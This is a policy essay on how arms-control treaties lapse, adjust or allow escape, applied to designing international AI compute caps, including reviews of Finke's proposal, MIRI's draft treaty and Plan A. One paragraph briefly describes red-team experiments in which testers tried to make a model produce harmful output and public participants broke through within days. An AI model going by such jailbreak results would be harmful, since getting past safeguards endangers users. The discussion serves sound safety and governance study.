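Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) lists the treaty's limits for each side: 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The treaty took effect in February 2011 for ten years, and the parties could extend it by up to five more.

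The extension nearly failed. In 2020 the Trump administration wanted a new agreement that included China, and the pandemic halted inspections. Joe Biden took office sixteen days before the treaty was due to expire, and the two governments extended it for the full five years with two days left.

Inspections never resumed. In February 2023, a year into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, alleging that the United States was not complying. The treaty let a party withdraw on three months' notice but had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits, but for the treaty's last three years each side had to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the other was staying within them.

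In autumn 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep to New START's limits for one more year, but Washington never gave a full answer, according to Mail.ru's *Гатилов* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

Those six months passed without negotiations. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In an interview for Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, blamed the lapse on American readiness to use spare nuclear capacity. This is one side's account, published by a Russian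 state outlet. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

The United States and Russia also each want other countries included. Peskov said in October that Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. China has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and it says those two must make deep cuts before it accepts limits.

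Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that they promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but announced no agreement on limits. The Straits Times's *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) says officials had expected little more.

New START's limits lasted a respectable fifteen years, through a sharp decline in relations. Its weakness was that it ended unless both governments agreed on something new. The Washington naval treaty, by contrast, would have continued after 1936 if nobody had given two years' notice, and the 1995 conference could choose only how long to extend the NPT. After New START's single extension, even a simple renewal would have needed a new treaty. The limits could therefore end without either government having to leave or take the blame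 for leaving. Expiry also reopened every question at once, including which countries should take part.

An approaching end date can weaken compliance. In the first example of the repeated game, a state complied if d, the weight it gives to the next period, was at least 1/3. If the agreement has only a probability q of surviving into each new period, q times d must be at least 1/3. A state with d = 0.9 will therefore comply only if it thinks renewal is at least 37 percent likely. The war in Ukraine better explains why Russia suspended New START three years before the treaty's end, though the suspension also fits this pattern.

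### Seven ways to end a limit on AI

Most proposals to limit AI assume the limit will eventually end, but few say how. Finke considers a compute cap signed by China and the members of NATO, when some other state might later be able to build advanced AI. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveyed defined the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would end.

Finke judges possible relaxation conditions by four criteria:

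- Accuracy: the condition is met only if the danger has really fallen, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a government keeps a plausible way out if its own assessment changes.
- Verifiability: all signatories can tell whether the condition has been met.
- Precedent: earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

The list runs from the criterion Finke considers most important to the one Finke considers least important. The ratings are qualitative judgements, made without a formal scoring method.

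| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limit has no planned end | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |
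| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |

A time limit is very easy to verify, but it can expire whether or not AI has become safer. Progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the most accurate condition because it concerns the danger itself, but it is hard to decide who should measure it. A council of experts could estimate the risk of catastrophe, though governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or be more or less cautious, and resent having to accept its verdict.

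Narrower tests would leave less to judgement. One option is to require a capable model that resists attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes an experiment where testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking one system, and none broke through on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people broke through within five days. Whether a model met such a condition would depend heavily on how long the test ran and who took part.

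An absence of incidents is weaker evidence than Finke's medium rating for accuracy suggests, because a good safety record for models below the cap is little evidence that more powerful models would be safe. Finke also points out that somebody who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose. Similarly, if the limit ends only once a global AI project is created, any state whose membership the project needs can keep the limit in force by refusing to join.

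Finke recommends a five-year agreement that combines several of these conditions. During the five years, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the agreement. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

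Leaving the conditions until later is sensible, since nobody can yet write a good test of whether advanced AI is safe, and governments may agree more easily if they don't have to settle on a test first. But the plan has the same weakness as New START, because a government that wanted the cap to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Drafters could instead make the cap continue until the parties agreed to relax it. That would protect the cap better, but by Fearon's reasoning it would also make the first negotiation harder.

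Five years may not teach the parties very much either. Suppose that without a cap, the chance of a serious accident would be 5 percent a year. Even if the cap did nothing, there would be a 77 percent chance of five years without a serious accident, so the parties could not tell from that record whether the cap had worked. This is the noise in Koremenos's model, and it is a reason to base conditions on safety research rather than on counts of accidents.

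### Preparing for the end date

Finke warns that if developers expect the agreement to lapse, they will use the remaining time to prepare. If a company's computing power kept doubling every six months under the cap, as in Gan's example, it would be 1,024 times as large after five years. A company that could only just reach the cap at signing could then start a run about a thousand times the cap on the day it ended. That jump might be more dangerous than the steady growth the agreement had interrupted.

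However, cheating late in Gan's pause is pointless only if the leader is ready to restart on schedule. The leader's preparations may therefore deter late cheating but make the day after the pause expires more dangerous.

A simple expiry would remove the whole cap at once. Raising it in steps would reduce the jump, and Finke imagines doing this once the parties have agreed on conditions. The parties could also restrict the number of chips, but that would require much wider monitoring of ordinary business use.

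### Whether four months is the right notice

Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and begins to build a data centre for them. Members should be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, but Finke uses the four-month record for any frontier data centre so far. About 28 percent of the 86 international agreements in a study by Koremenos and Allison Nau had a shorter notice period.

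Four months' notice looks adequate for that scenario. Even if members detected the construction only halfway through and gave notice at once, they would be free of the agreement two months after the data centre opened. The outsider would still need perhaps another three months to train its model, and a training run at the cap would only bring it roughly level with the members.

Four months' notice could be far too long when another member breaches the treaty. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause but only 5.74 months two years later. If the injured party had to serve four months' notice and then needed a month to restart development, it would have seven months to detect and judge a breach at the start of the pause, but only about three weeks two years later. The treaty should therefore let a party suspend its obligations at once after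 a serious breach, and require notice for withdrawals made for other reasons.

The notice period also protects the members who stay. A country that plans to leave can prepare its data and chips before giving notice, so the others may have only four months to respond. They could probably restart their own development in that time. Saving the agreement would be harder, because they would have to find out what the departing country wanted, agree on an offer and win support for it at home. Japan gave the other naval powers two years' notice in 1934, and they still failed to keep it in the treaty.

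Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state could realistically build advanced AI, partly because of disputes over how states used such clauses in the ABM Treaty and the NPT. Finke also cites the relative success of the Washington naval treaty. That is a strange precedent, since Japan ended the treaty by using its notice clause. Without a withdrawal clause, a government that no longer wanted to comply could still suspend its participation, as Russia did with New START, or cheat in secret.

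## Changing the limits without reopening the agreement

A party that dislikes a treaty's terms can put up with them, leave or, if the treaty can be changed, try to change them. Governments usually change a treaty by amending it, which is much like making a new one. The parties negotiate a text, and each government then has to ratify it, often with its legislature's approval. Any party can ask for something in return for its consent, so a proposal to alter one number can reopen the rest of the agreement. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it, so the parties may end up with different obligations.

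An adjustment procedure avoids this by specifying in advance which numbers may change and who may change them. Governments accept the procedure when they ratify the treaty, so later changes need no new ratification. In *Rational design in motion*, Thompson (2010) distinguishes these changes, which apply to every party, from provisions that let a single party depart from the rules. He expects states to want common changes when they are all uncertain about the same thing, such as how dangerous a chemical is, and individual relief when each is uncertain about its own circumstances.

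### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known adjustment procedure belongs to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The most important of these were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. An adjustment goes through four steps:

1. Panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects, the available technology and the costs, at least once every four years.
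2. A party proposes a new amount or date for a cut, and the protocol's secretariat sends the proposal to every party at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the proposal, as long as it has a majority among developing countries and another among the rest.
4. The United Nations notifies the parties of the decision. Six months later it binds all of them, including any that voted against it.

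The parties have in fact adopted every adjustment by consensus, though the possibility of a vote may have made holdouts more willing to compromise.

The procedure covers only chemicals that the protocol already lists. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. In September 2007 the parties used an adjustment to bring forward the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a substitute for CFCs that does less harm to ozone, by about ten years. The change bound every party by the following May. In October 2016 the parties agreed on an amendment to add hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm ozone but warm the climate. The United States did not ratify it until 2022.

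For CFCs, the parties replaced the original schedule twice in five years. These were the limits for developed countries:

| Agreed at | Earlier steps, compared with 1986 | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from mid-1989; 20 percent cut from mid-1993 | 50 percent cut from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50 percent cut from 1995; 85 percent from 1997 | Complete phase-out from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75 percent cut from 1994 | Complete phase-out from 1996 |

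Developing countries had longer, and had to end their use of CFCs by 2010.

Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but its cause was still unproven when governments signed the protocol. Research flights around the time of the signing linked the hole to chlorine from CFCs, and it soon became clear that halving CFC use would not be enough. Without an adjustment procedure, governments would have had to ratify new limits in 1990 and again in 1992 while the damage continued.

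### What else made the ozone limits work

The procedure let the parties act quickly, but they also had good reasons to want deeper cuts. In 1988 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. Companies with substitutes to sell stood to gain from a faster phase-out. The American government had estimated that the United States would benefit from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, mainly because fewer people would get skin cancer.

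Poorer countries joined partly because other countries covered their costs. In 1990 the parties set up a fund for this, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did. The protocol also banned trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers.

In the repeated game described earlier, substitutes and the fund raised the payoff of complying, C, and the trade ban lowered the payoff of doing without the agreement. Complying with a compute cap would probably become less attractive over time, since the models it forbids may look more valuable every year. The ozone treaty's parties tightened their limits as the limits became cheaper to meet, which is weak evidence that governments would tighten a limit that required them to give up more each year.

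A binding adjustment did not guarantee compliance either. Russia missed the 1996 deadline and kept making CFCs until 2000, when it closed its last plants with money from foreign donors.

A similar procedure has worked much less well for whaling. Under a 1946 convention, the International Whaling Commission can change catch limits by a three-quarters vote, though a government that objects in time is exempt. In 1982 the commission voted to reduce the limits for commercial whaling to zero. Norway objected and still hunts whales. Japan also objected but withdrew its objection under American pressure, went on killing whales under research permits, and left the commission in 2019. These governments had joined a treaty to manage the whaling industry, but a majority later wanted to use it to end the industry, and whalers had no substitute to sell.

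### Rush-Bagot and informal reinterpretation

The Rush-Bagot agreement has lasted more than two centuries without an adjustment procedure. It allowed the United States and Britain each one armed vessel on Lake Ontario, one on Lake Champlain and two on the upper lakes. No vessel could exceed 100 tons or carry more than one 18-pound gun. Either side could leave on six months' notice.

The two governments did not always keep to these numbers. Britain armed extra vessels during the Canadian rebellions of 1837 and 1838, and in 1843 the United States launched the *Michigan*, an iron warship of nearly 600 tons, over British protests. In November 1864, after Confederate agents had used Canada as a base for raids, the United States gave notice that it would end the agreement. It withdrew the notice the following March, as the Civil War was ending.

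The later changes were much friendlier. In several exchanges of notes between 1939 and 1946, the United States and Canada agreed that shipyards on the lakes could build warships for use at sea and that each navy could keep training vessels on the lakes. When the American Coast Guard mounted machine guns on its lake patrol boats in the 2000s, both governments treated them as police weapons, which the agreement did not cover.

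By then neither country feared the other's navy, and a limit of 100 tons and one cannon no longer prevented anything either wanted to do. The agreement survives partly because it has become obsolete. Departures from the text in the 1830s and 1840s had caused protests, but reinterpreting it was easy once the two countries were friends. The United States and China could not rely on reinterpretation to change an AI limit, because each would have reason to suspect that the other's looser reading was an attempt to cheat.

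### The treaty on conventional forces in Europe

Rivals who need to amend an agreement may never bring the amendment into force. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe of 1990 set equal ceilings for NATO and the Warsaw Pact on tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Its members destroyed about 70,000 pieces of equipment, according to Kühn's *Institutional Resilience, Deterrence and the Transition to Zero Nuclear Weapons*. But the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, before the treaty entered into force. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, their tanks still counted towards the same ceiling as Russia's.

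Kühn writes that Russia increasingly saw the treaty as protection against the military consequences of NATO's expansion, and pressed for a version that reflected the new balance. In November 1999 the parties signed an adapted treaty, which replaced the bloc ceilings with limits for each country. All 30 parties had to ratify it before it could take effect. The NATO members refused until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the summit where the treaty was signed. Russia ratified the adapted treaty but did not complete the withdrawals, so it never took effect.

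The old treaty then broke down in stages. Russia suspended it in December 2007, and in 2011 the NATO members stopped sending Russia data about their forces. In March 2015 Russia quit the treaty's consultative group. Russia still claimed to be within the overall ceilings, but Kühn notes that nobody could verify this. Russia gave notice of withdrawal in June 2023 and left that November, the same month the NATO members suspended the treaty.

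The parties had agreed on the new ceilings by 1999, but a dispute about troops in two small countries kept them from taking effect. An adjustment procedure would have separated the ceilings from that dispute only if no party could block it. Under a consensus rule, NATO members could have blocked the new ceilings for the same reason they withheld ratification. Under majority voting, NATO would have had more votes than Russia and its allies, so Russia would hardly have agreed to that rule.

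In *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) scored 19 European agreements since 1918 to test whether agreements do better when states delegate more to the body that runs them. He found that the overall amount of delegation was only weakly related to success. The involvement of outside states seemed to matter far more. By his scores, eight of the nine agreements that involved outside states were fully successful, compared with one of the ten that did not.

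That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the successes concern small areas such as the Åland Islands, and Lippert also rates the 2008 Georgian ceasefire plan as fully successful, although Russian troops have stayed in the breakaway regions. Only two of the 19 agreements score above zero for the power to modify the mandate, and neither was fully successful. European arms control therefore offers almost no experience with limits that a body can revise.

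The Chemical Weapons Convention, which is outside that group, has strict rules for amendments and an easier procedure for technical changes, including changes to its lists of chemicals. The parties first changed those lists in 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents, a year after attackers had used one in the English city of Salisbury. But the convention already forbade all toxic chemicals meant as weapons, and nearly every member regarded it as banning these agents, so the change required little of them.

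### Escape clauses

Sometimes the common limit is right but one party temporarily cannot keep to it. An escape clause lets that party suspend its obligations without breaking or leaving the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) explains why nearly every trade agreement has one. Governments cannot foresee how strongly their industries will demand protection. A fall in prices or a change in technology may create so much pressure that a government raises tariffs despite its promises. If its partners then retaliate by abandoning the agreement, all the parties lose a deal they still want.

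A government that uses the clause must make a concession in return. Under the rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a government that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporting country or accept equivalent barriers against its own exports. It could then resume cooperating with its reputation intact. Rosendorff and Milner argue that the concession must be large enough to deter constant use of the clause, which would leave the agreement achieving little, but small enough that a government under severe pressure will use the clause rather than quit.

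The repeated game gives a simple version of this argument. Let k be the cost of using the clause for one period. In an ordinary period, a state gains T − C by departing from the limit, so k has to be larger than that to deter routine use. Quitting costs the state the value of all future cooperation, d(C − R)/(1 − d), so k has to be smaller than that. The clause works if

T − C < k < d(C − R)/(1 − d).

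With the earlier values, T = 4, C = 3, R = 1 and d = 1/2, k must be between 1 and 2. Suppose k is 1.5 and domestic pressure raises T to 7 for one period.

| What the state does | Total payoff in an ordinary period | Total payoff when T rises to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | 6 | 6 |
| Uses the clause, then complies again | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Quits | 5 | 8 |

The state complies in ordinary times, uses the clause under pressure, and never quits. The example leaves out the chance of further pressure in later periods. If d falls to 1/3, the two limits on k become equal and no value of k works. That is also the lowest d at which the state complies in ordinary times, so an escape clause can help an agreement survive a period of pressure only if the agreement is already self-enforcing in ordinary times.

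Trade practice fits the prediction that governments will use an exemption more when they have to give up less in return. A government that accuses foreign companies of dumping, or selling below a fair price, can impose duties without compensating anyone. From 1995 to 2020, governments opened more than 6,000 dumping investigations but only about 400 under the main escape clause. This may be partly because dumping duties can target a few exporters, whereas the main clause generally applies to imports from every country.

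Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. Fearon found that governments bargain harder when the terms will bind them for a long time. If a government can get temporary relief later, it has less need to fight over the original division. Their model assumes two identical countries, though, so it cannot show whether a clause would favour the stronger side.

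They mention the SALT treaties as agreements without such a clause. One likely reason is that a country can remove a tariff after a year with little lasting effect, while a missile built during an exemption still exists when the exemption ends.

AI models would cause the same problem. Suppose a wave of cyberattacks led a government to seek permission for one training run above the cap, to build a defensive model. It would keep the model, and everything its researchers had learned, after it went back to complying. The remedy used in trade agreements, letting other parties depart from the rules to the same extent, would produce two forbidden models instead of one. The parties could make the exemption less attractive in other ways, for example by requiring the government to train under foreign inspection, restrict the model to the agreed use and later destroy it. But if one run could bring a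 decisive lead, T − C would be larger than anything the state could lose by quitting, and no penalty for using the exemption would work.

### Who can change the AI thresholds

The European Union already has a procedure for adjusting its compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the AI Act says the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the figure of 10^25 FLOP. Delegated acts are rules the Commission makes under powers from an existing law. The full paragraph, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, and requires a change when one is needed to reflect the state of the art. The European Parliament and the member governments have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three.

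The Commission's published text still gives 10^25, so the Commission has apparently not used the power. It may not have needed to, because it can also classify a single model as posing systemic risk if the model is as capable as those above the threshold, even if it took less computation to train. A panel of scientists can prompt the Commission to do so.

Changing the rest of the AI Act takes a new law. The first substantive amendment, which postponed many of the duties for high-risk AI systems, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had proposed it the previous November, and it took effect six days before the first of those duties would have applied. In California, even changing the number that defines a frontier model takes an act of the legislature. A state department will review the definition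 every year, but it can only recommend changes.

The EU's members share courts and a parliament and had already delegated many such powers to the Commission, so none of this required rival states to trust one another. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would create a similar power between the United States and China. The head of its technical body could change the compute thresholds immediately if inaction posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless approved by an executive council, which would at first consist only of the United States and China, each with a veto.

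Amendments to the main text would also need only the council's consensus, although they would bind every party. Other governments could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. Revision would therefore be much faster than under the Montreal Protocol, where a majority of developing countries can block an adjustment. Governments outside the council may be reluctant to sign on those terms.

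The emergency power is also weaker than it seems, because China could refuse to approve a lower threshold after thirty days if it thought the change favoured the United States. Elsewhere, the draft gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, and it is unclear whether a member could use that veto before the thirty days are up.

### Agreeing to limits not yet set

The three procedures differ greatly in speed.

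| Procedure | Time before a change takes effect | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | At least a year after the proposal | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries |
| EU delegated act | Usually three to six months after the Commission adopts it | The European Parliament or the member governments |
| Emergency change in MIRI's draft | None, but it lapses after 30 days | The United States or China, by withholding approval |

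If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a dangerous capability will need only a third as much computation by the time an adjustment on the ozone treaty's timetable takes effect. In thirty days, the computation needed would fall by about 9 percent. A body that can act quickly is therefore much better at keeping a cap effective, but governments would have to accept limits that nobody has yet set.

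Jacobson described this difficulty in 1984 as one of the main obstacles to disarmament between the wars. States insist on being able to stop an international body from acting against their interests, but giving them that power destroys any confidence others might have in the body. Negotiators had considered complicated forms of majority voting, but none had solved the problem.

A change in the cap would also affect the parties unequally. Suppose training a model for some valuable task takes the leading country 10^24 operations and the follower, whose algorithms are less efficient, 3 × 10^24. If the technical body lowers the cap from 10^25 to 2 × 10^24, only the leading country can still train the model, even if the body's reasons are purely scientific. Both governments would foresee such decisions and fight over who runs the body and which experts advise it.

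Flexible rules can also weaken an agreement. Thompson studied the negotiations over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and found that uncertainty explained its original flexibility well, but that later changes owed more to selfish interests and bargaining power. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, it could hardly enter into force without Russia and Japan, and both won generous credits for the carbon absorbed by their forests. A government whose participation is essential to an AI agreement could likewise use an AI body's power to change the limits to get a higher cap.

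American courts might resist too. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that it could not enforce a decision by the Montreal Protocol's members about exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. The judges doubted that the constitution allowed an international body to make American law. The case did not involve an adjustment. Congress could avoid the problem by authorising an American agency to adopt new limits, but it would then have to trust the international body as well.

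Adjustment powers can be valuable even to states that worry about them. Helfer (2013), in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares flexible provisions to insurance, because they let a government revise or even renounce its commitments if the benefits turn out smaller than it expected. They reassure a government that fears being stuck with too strict a limit, but one that fears the limit will become too loose needs a power to tighten it that others cannot easily veto.

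Drafters could reduce the risk to both by limiting how much the body may change the cap. If it could lower the cap by at most a factor of three each year, a cap of 10^26 FLOP could fall no further than about 4 × 10^23 in five years, and every government would know this when it signed. The treaty could let such cuts stand until the parties agreed to reverse them, and require consensus to raise the cap above its original level. The cap would then work much more like the limits in the Montreal Protocol, where adjustments stay in force until the parties change them. But if efficiency improved sixteenfold each year, as MIRI's highest estimates suggest, even the largest permitted cuts would be far too small to offset the gains, and the parties would have to negotiate again.

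## What current AI agreements and drafts provide

As of early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any numerical limit for AI training, so the problems of adjusting or ending a limit arise only in drafts. The United States and China have reached much looser understandings. Researchers have drafted stricter schemes, which differ in what they restrict and how the restriction is meant to end.

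### The understandings of 2026

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the Trump administration's term for AI, while Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026) links to a report dated 11 November that the countries had launched a new AI dialogue.

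Talks and a reporting channel are easy to keep because they do not limit what either country builds. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which never required either side to give up a weapon, has outlived most of the arms treaties between them.

Trump and Xi went a little further in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His words, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, leave the scope unclear. He referred to "any military decisions", but also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person to take part even in deciding whether to shoot down an incoming missile, while under the second a general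 could approve an offensive and leave the choice of targets to machines.

No published text resolves this. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That is vaguer than Bessent's account and does not mention armed forces. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. These accounts also give no duration or terms for leaving. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That covered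 much less, but the White House put it in writing.

The promise is easy to keep today but could become harder. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to act faster than their adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the United States plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its own use of AI and drones. An officer who has two seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is still "involved", so the promise could become obsolete without anyone breaking it.

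Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But after the summit, Frudd reports, he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", so he may object to global rules more than to a bargain with China. The United States would still be trying to win the AI race under any such bargain. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

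The leaders of the G20, the group of the largest economies, are due to meet on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) reports that the American government has narrowed the agenda to its own economic priorities. Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales* lists the priorities it named when it took over the group's presidency: lighter regulation, secure energy supplies and new technology. Given these priorities, a limit on AI would be surprising.

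### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's researchers published their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. They define artificial superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much training would produce it, they set low limits on training.

| Training run | Rule |
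|---|---|
| New model, up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report of code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved methods only |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

These limits would constrain developers from the first day. The ban on new models starts at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in California's law, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about three times that limit. Early compliance would therefore be better evidence of the parties' intentions than compliance with a cap above anything they planned to train.

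Most of the verification concerns chips. Article V would require each government to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to a declared site within 120 days. Each government would then update a register of these chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

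Article VI extends the tracking to chip factories and lets the executive council of the United States and China limit yearly production. In Gan's model, growth in computing power shortens the response window, and a production limit would slow that growth. Under Article VII, inspectors would watch the sites with cameras, measure their power use and re-run some of the declared work. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

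A group that stayed under the 16-chip limit could hardly break the training ban by accident. MIRI's researchers calculate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. But the banned level is only 100 times the level that needs no approval. If algorithmic efficiency multiplies by g each year, an unsupervised run will match what a run at the edge of the ban can do today after

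ln(100)/ln(g)

years. That is about 4.2 years if g is 3, and only 20 months if g is 16.

Article VIII therefore bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also covers research on more efficient AI chips and on ways to spread a training run across many small sites. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI's researchers estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor. If the ban held the yearly gain to a factor of 1.5, the hundredfold margin would last more than 11 years. However, a few people with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI, and MIRI's researchers admit that this would be hard to detect.

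The draft sets short deadlines for responding to suspected cheating. An accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and it must open a suspected site within 24 hours once the council calls for an inspection. But the council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block one on their own territory. Each could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. To detect violations by either country, the draft relies instead on the two countries' intelligence services and on whistleblowers, whom members would offer asylum.

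Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions" without waiting for the council. These include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and air strikes on data centres. They should be a last resort, and the council reviews them afterwards. Other members promise not to retaliate if the actions are measured. This is a serious threat to a small country. It is least convincing between the United States and China, the two countries whose compliance matters most, because a strike by either on the other's data centres could start a nuclear war, and each government might doubt that the other would risk it.

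MIRI's researchers want the agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years solving problems of AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The parties might also require strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI. These are suggestions for future leaders, and there is no agreed test for when to lift the restrictions.

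Leaving the agreement would not restore a country's freedom to train large models. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, and Article XII allows force against non-members too. Both should discourage withdrawal. But the threat of force also weakens one benefit of a withdrawal clause, because a government that faced the same threat for leaving openly as for cheating in secret would have less reason to leave openly.

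### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes a bargain that lets AI keep improving for several years. The group published the proposal, called Plan A, in July 2026 as a scenario running to 2040. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without action by the American and Chinese governments.

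The main steps, according to Gan and two accounts by others, *Introducing Plan A* (2026) and *Executive summary*, are these:

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to avoid a race. They declare their chips, and new training stops while they negotiate the rules.
2. In the early 2030s companies resume training in data centres that both governments can audit. They have to publish their algorithms. The governments raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate.
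3. In 2035 development pauses at the level of the best human experts. Researchers use these models, under heavy guard, to work on alignment.
4. In 2040, once people are confident that the models are aligned, development restarts.

China might accept the plan because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States would have to concede more, since it would give up a lead it currently believes it has.

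The group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. MIRI's researchers argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not the percentage. Even 1.5 percent of a million H100 chips is 15,000, which under the assumptions used earlier could perform about 5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, or 50 times MIRI's limit. Plan A can tolerate more unmonitored chips because the models it allows would keep improving until 2035, which would make them harder for a hidden project to overtake. But companies would also help the hidden project by publishing algorithms.

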